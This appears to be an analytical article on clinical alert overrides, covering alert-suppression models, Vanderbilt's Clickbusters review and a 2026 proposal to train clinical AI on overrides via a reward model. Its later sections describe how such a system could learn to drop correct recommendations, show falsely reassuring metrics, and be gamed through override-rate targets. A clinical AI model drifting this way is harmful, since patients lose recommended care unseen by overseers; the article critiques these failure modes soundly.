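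Override counts alone can't show that an alert is faulty. Al Wahsh and colleagues describe the eight alerts with consistently high counts as malfunctioning, but the panel explained that regulations required four of them. Another alert reminded physicians to verify the patient's medications on admission, and staff took no action 99% of the 303,166 times it appeared. It fired when a physician opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it, so the physician was right to close the alert, and the hospital needed to change when it fired.

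Screening by counts tends to find alerts that appear very often or have suddenly become more frequent, but it can miss a rule that has misfired at a steady, modest rate since its first day. Angry comments can expose such a rule. With either method, someone checks the rule before changing it, so an unreasonable complaint takes some staff time but does not harm patients.

### Hiding alerts that clinicians will probably ignore

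Some hospitals have tried to predict which alerts clinicians will ignore and hide those alerts. Researchers at eight Partners hospitals built a model for alerts about duplicate laboratory tests, using 60,399 past alerts. They estimated that hiding the alerts least likely to succeed could have spared clinicians more than 1,900 alerts and led to fewer than 200 extra tests. That tradeoff seems good for blood tests, but it might not be for alerts about dangerous drug combinations.

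Clinicians were less likely to cancel the duplicate test if the patient's previous result had been abnormal, which is often a good reason to repeat it. A hospital could write that exception into the rule instead of using a model to predict which alerts to hide. Siru Liu and her colleagues at Vanderbilt took this approach, according to VUMC News' *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024). They trained a model on two years of responses to alerts, examined which patient characteristics led it to predict a dismissal, and used these to suggest changes to the alerts' logic. Staff can then judge whether a proposed exception makes clinical sense before it suppresses any alerts.

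Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, hid alerts from working clinicians. Their system, SmartCDS, filtered reminders to vaccinate patients against shingles at a New York academic health system. Each day it estimated how likely the clinician was to respond to the reminder at each of the next day's appointments, and it hid reminders that scored below a threshold. The researchers turned the system on every other week for six weeks.

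| Weekly average | System off | System on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reminders shown | 6,124 | 3,541 |
| Reminders clinicians responded to | 1,162 | 1,118 |
| Response rate | 19% | 32% |
| Vaccine orders | 331 | 326 |

Removing reminders that clinicians would have ignored raised the response rate by two thirds. Clinicians responded to slightly fewer reminders in total and ordered about the same number of vaccines. The remaining reminders were no better than before, and the higher rate does not show that clinicians had become more receptive.

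Stable vaccine orders are the more important result, but each condition lasted only three weeks. Based on a rough calculation from the published averages and their spread, the data don't rule out a drop of more than 10% in orders.

SmartCDS also depends on a questionable assumption by Chen, Chokshi and colleagues that the low response to the reminders is a sign that clinicians considered most of them inappropriate. Individual clinicians' response rates ranged from 0% to 92%, and a clinician's own history most influenced whether the system hid a reminder. A doctor who never responds would therefore stop seeing most reminders, though that doctor's patients may need the vaccine as much as anyone else's. The system always showed the reminder at a patient's first primary care visit, which gives some protection.

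### Clickbusters

Vanderbilt's Clickbusters programme relied on people to decide which alerts to change. It began in 2020 as a grassroots effort to reduce alert fatigue, according to VUMC News' *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022). *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* describes the ten steps participants followed, which included reviewing an alert's data and the clinical evidence for it, discussing possible improvements with the people affected, and testing the changes before release. The programme also made the work a game to attract participants.

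Before the Clickbusters programme, Vanderbilt's 419 alerts appeared about 488,000 times a week. In two three-month rounds, participants reviewed 84 of the alerts and cut the weekly total by more than 70,000, or about 15%. Only about 43,000 of the original weekly appearances had interrupted anyone, so at least 27,000 of the removed appearances must have been passive, meaning clinicians could have ignored them without a click.

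The review process is better evidence of improvement than the 15% fall, because people who knew the clinical evidence had looked at each alert. The fall doesn't show whether the remaining alerts were better, or whether clinicians overrode a smaller share of them. To confirm the improvement, a hospital could ask reviewers to judge a sample of alerts from before and after the changes without knowing which period each alert came from. It should also check that clinicians still take the actions the alerts were meant to prompt.

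Time saved is a weak argument for removing alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or less than five seconds each. If removing poor alerts helps patients, it is probably because clinicians pay more attention to the remaining ones, which a count of alerts can't measure.

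### Overrides as training data

In *Learning from Disagreement*, published in April 2026, Singh, Gupta and colleagues propose a more ambitious use, which is to train clinical AI on overrides much as developers train chatbots on people's preferences. People compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A doctor who rejects a recommendation and does something else has also made such a comparison. She is an expert, and the developer can later find out what happened to the patient.

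Developers learn more when a doctor changes a recommendation than when the doctor rejects it. Halving a suggested dose, for example, implies that the drug was right but the dose was too high.

Not every override reflects a preference, so Singh and colleagues sort them into five types and propose a different use for each.

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What the developer updates | Example |
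| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context | She knows something about the patient that the system doesn't | The patient information the system uses | The patient has told her he isn't taking his medicines |
| Judgement | She has the same information and disagrees | The reward model | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is high |
| Workflow | She agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools | Nothing, and the override is left out of the preference data | She will counsel the patient next week |
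| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence | The system's information about the organisation | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval |
| Capability | She lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | A separate model of each clinician's skill | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient |

None of the five types is distrust of the software. The nurse practitioner in the last row accepts that the guidelines recommend the drug but doubts his own ability to start it safely. An analyst who attributed his override to distrust would be wrong, and training the nurse practitioner to trust the system would not teach him how to start the drug safely.

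Clinicians do not label their overrides this way, so software would have to infer the type from what the clinician did instead, her earlier overrides, how colleagues responded to similar advice, and any reason she gave. This will often be difficult. For example, some clinicians who overrode the kidney patients' blood pressure alert wrote that they were leaving the matter to another physician. They may have been short of time, following a local rule, or unsure how to adjust the treatment.

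Singh and colleagues work for the company Altitude and developed the proposal while trying to improve clinicians' skills in a live deployment. They do not report testing whether the inferred types match clinicians' actual reasons or whether a system trained this way gives better advice, though they say validation is under way. For now, the proposal is best read as a careful account of what could go wrong when a developer trains on overrides.

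### A correct recommendation that most clinicians reject

In the main example, an AI system advises 50 primary care clinicians to start a patient with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor. Guidelines recommend these drugs, which reduce hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. Fifteen clinicians start the drug, and the other 35 (70%) refer the patient to a cardiologist because they don't feel able to start it themselves. If every response counts equally, the reward model learns to score referral higher, and the system stops recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*.

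Their remedy is to give more weight to clinicians who are skilled in the relevant field. Each clinician has a capability score κ between 0 and 1, and

weight = β₀ + β₁ × κ

where β₀ is the weight of a clinician with no measured skill and β₁ sets how much skill adds. The probability that a clinician prefers her own action a to the recommendation r is

P(a preferred to r) = σ(weight × [R(a) − R(r)])

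R is the value of an action for that patient, which the reward model is trained to estimate. σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and large positive numbers approaching 100%. A skilled clinician's choices therefore closely follow the real difference in value, while a clinician with a low weight chooses more randomly. R also depends on how the organisation is paid, so "value" here is partly economic.

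During training, each response also counts in proportion to the clinician's weight, so the weight applies twice and training moves the model towards the side with the larger sum of squared weights. Singh and colleagues give the 35 clinicians a capability of about 0.2 but don't choose values for β₀ and β₁. In the table, β₀ is 1, the 15 clinicians who accept have the highest possible capability, 1, and β₁ takes three different values.

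| β₁ | Weight per override | Weight per acceptance | 35 × override weight squared | 15 × acceptance weight squared | The model favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 35 | 15 | Referral |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 42 | 34 | Referral |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3 | 69 | 135 | The drug |

The correction works in this example only if β₁ is more than about three quarters of β₀. If at most one clinician in 26 accepted the advice, no positive values of β₀ and β₁ would be enough. Singh and colleagues require only that both be positive, so they go too far in calling the framework robust to suppression bias "by construction".

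The capability scores are a bigger problem because the system estimates a clinician's skill from how well the reward model predicts her choices, so clinicians who agree with the model look skilled. If the model starts from guidelines that favour the drug, the 15 who prescribe it get high scores. If it has already learned to favour referral, the 35 who refer get them, and their overrides gain weight. The system could score a doctor as incapable and discount her objections when she is right and the model is wrong.

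Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and warn that the model could settle on clinicians' shared biases. Giving experienced clinicians more weight would reinforce any bad habits they share. The plan to show supervisors a dashboard of clinicians' capability could make this worse, because it would give clinicians a personal reason to agree with the system.

### Advice that nobody sees

Once the system stops recommending the heart failure drug, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so no new record can show that dropping the recommendation was a mistake. Singh and colleagues call this the *no-self-correction problem*.

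In one illustration, an organisation has taught its clinicians to refer few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override the system's advice to refer, so the system recommends referral less often. Some patients who need a cardiologist get worse, but nobody connects this with the missing advice. The override rate is low and the capability estimates are stable, so the system appears to be working well by the usual measures.

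Singh and colleagues propose several safeguards, including checking the reward model against patients' outcomes in cases kept out of training and rejecting a model whose preferred actions are associated with worse outcomes. This comparison can mislead, because patients whom clinicians refer to a cardiologist may have been sicker to begin with. Outcome data also have gaps, because patients change insurers or get treatment elsewhere, and records capture hospital stays better than a slow decline at home.

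Auditing the system against clinical guidelines doesn't depend on outcomes or overrides. The auditor needs a list of both the recommendations the system still makes and those it has stopped making. In the heart failure example, the audit would immediately show that a recommended drug was missing. It would be less useful where guidelines don't cover a case or are out of date.

The system can also occasionally show some suppressed recommendations again. SmartCDS restored every reminder in alternate weeks, which gave the researchers a comparison they could not get from hidden reminders. A hospital could instead continuously restore a small random share.

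Restoring advice doesn't help much if clinicians rejected it because they lacked the skill to follow it, since most of them will reject it again. Restoring the advice on the heart failure drug would take an outcome check or a guideline audit, and clinicians would also need practical help. Singh and colleagues suggest showing less experienced clinicians the relevant test results, a dosing schedule and a date for the next blood test beside the recommendation.

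### The override rate as a target

Despite these warnings, Singh and colleagues make falling override rates a goal for both highly skilled and less skilled clinicians. They would interpret a fall among the highly skilled as a sign of better recommendations, and a fall among the less skilled as a sign of growing skill. They consider the problem approximately solved when both rates are low and similar. Splitting the rate by skill is more informative than a single average, but both rates could also fall because clinicians had stopped checking the advice or because the system had stopped giving advice that was hard to follow.

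Suppose a system makes 1,000 correct recommendations. Clinicians override 45 of the 900 easy ones and 70 of the 100 difficult ones, for an override rate of 11.5%. If the developer removes the difficult recommendations, the rate falls to 5%. The 30 patients whose clinicians had followed the difficult recommendations may now go without the recommended treatment, and the other 70 are no better off.

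Rewarding hospital managers for a lower override rate makes it more tempting for them to hide unpopular alerts, turn them into hard stops that nobody can override, or make overriding so tedious that tired doctors give in. Each change would lower the rate without improving the advice. There is also no established target rate, and even the best number of alerts is unknown, as *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* notes.

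If a hospital does set a target, it should pair the override rate with a count of the care it wants patients to receive, as Chen, Chokshi and colleagues did with vaccine orders. For the heart failure drug, that would be the number of eligible patients who start it within, say, three months. The count should include every eligible patient, even those for whom the system made no recommendation, because otherwise it would miss patients whose recommendations the system had suppressed.
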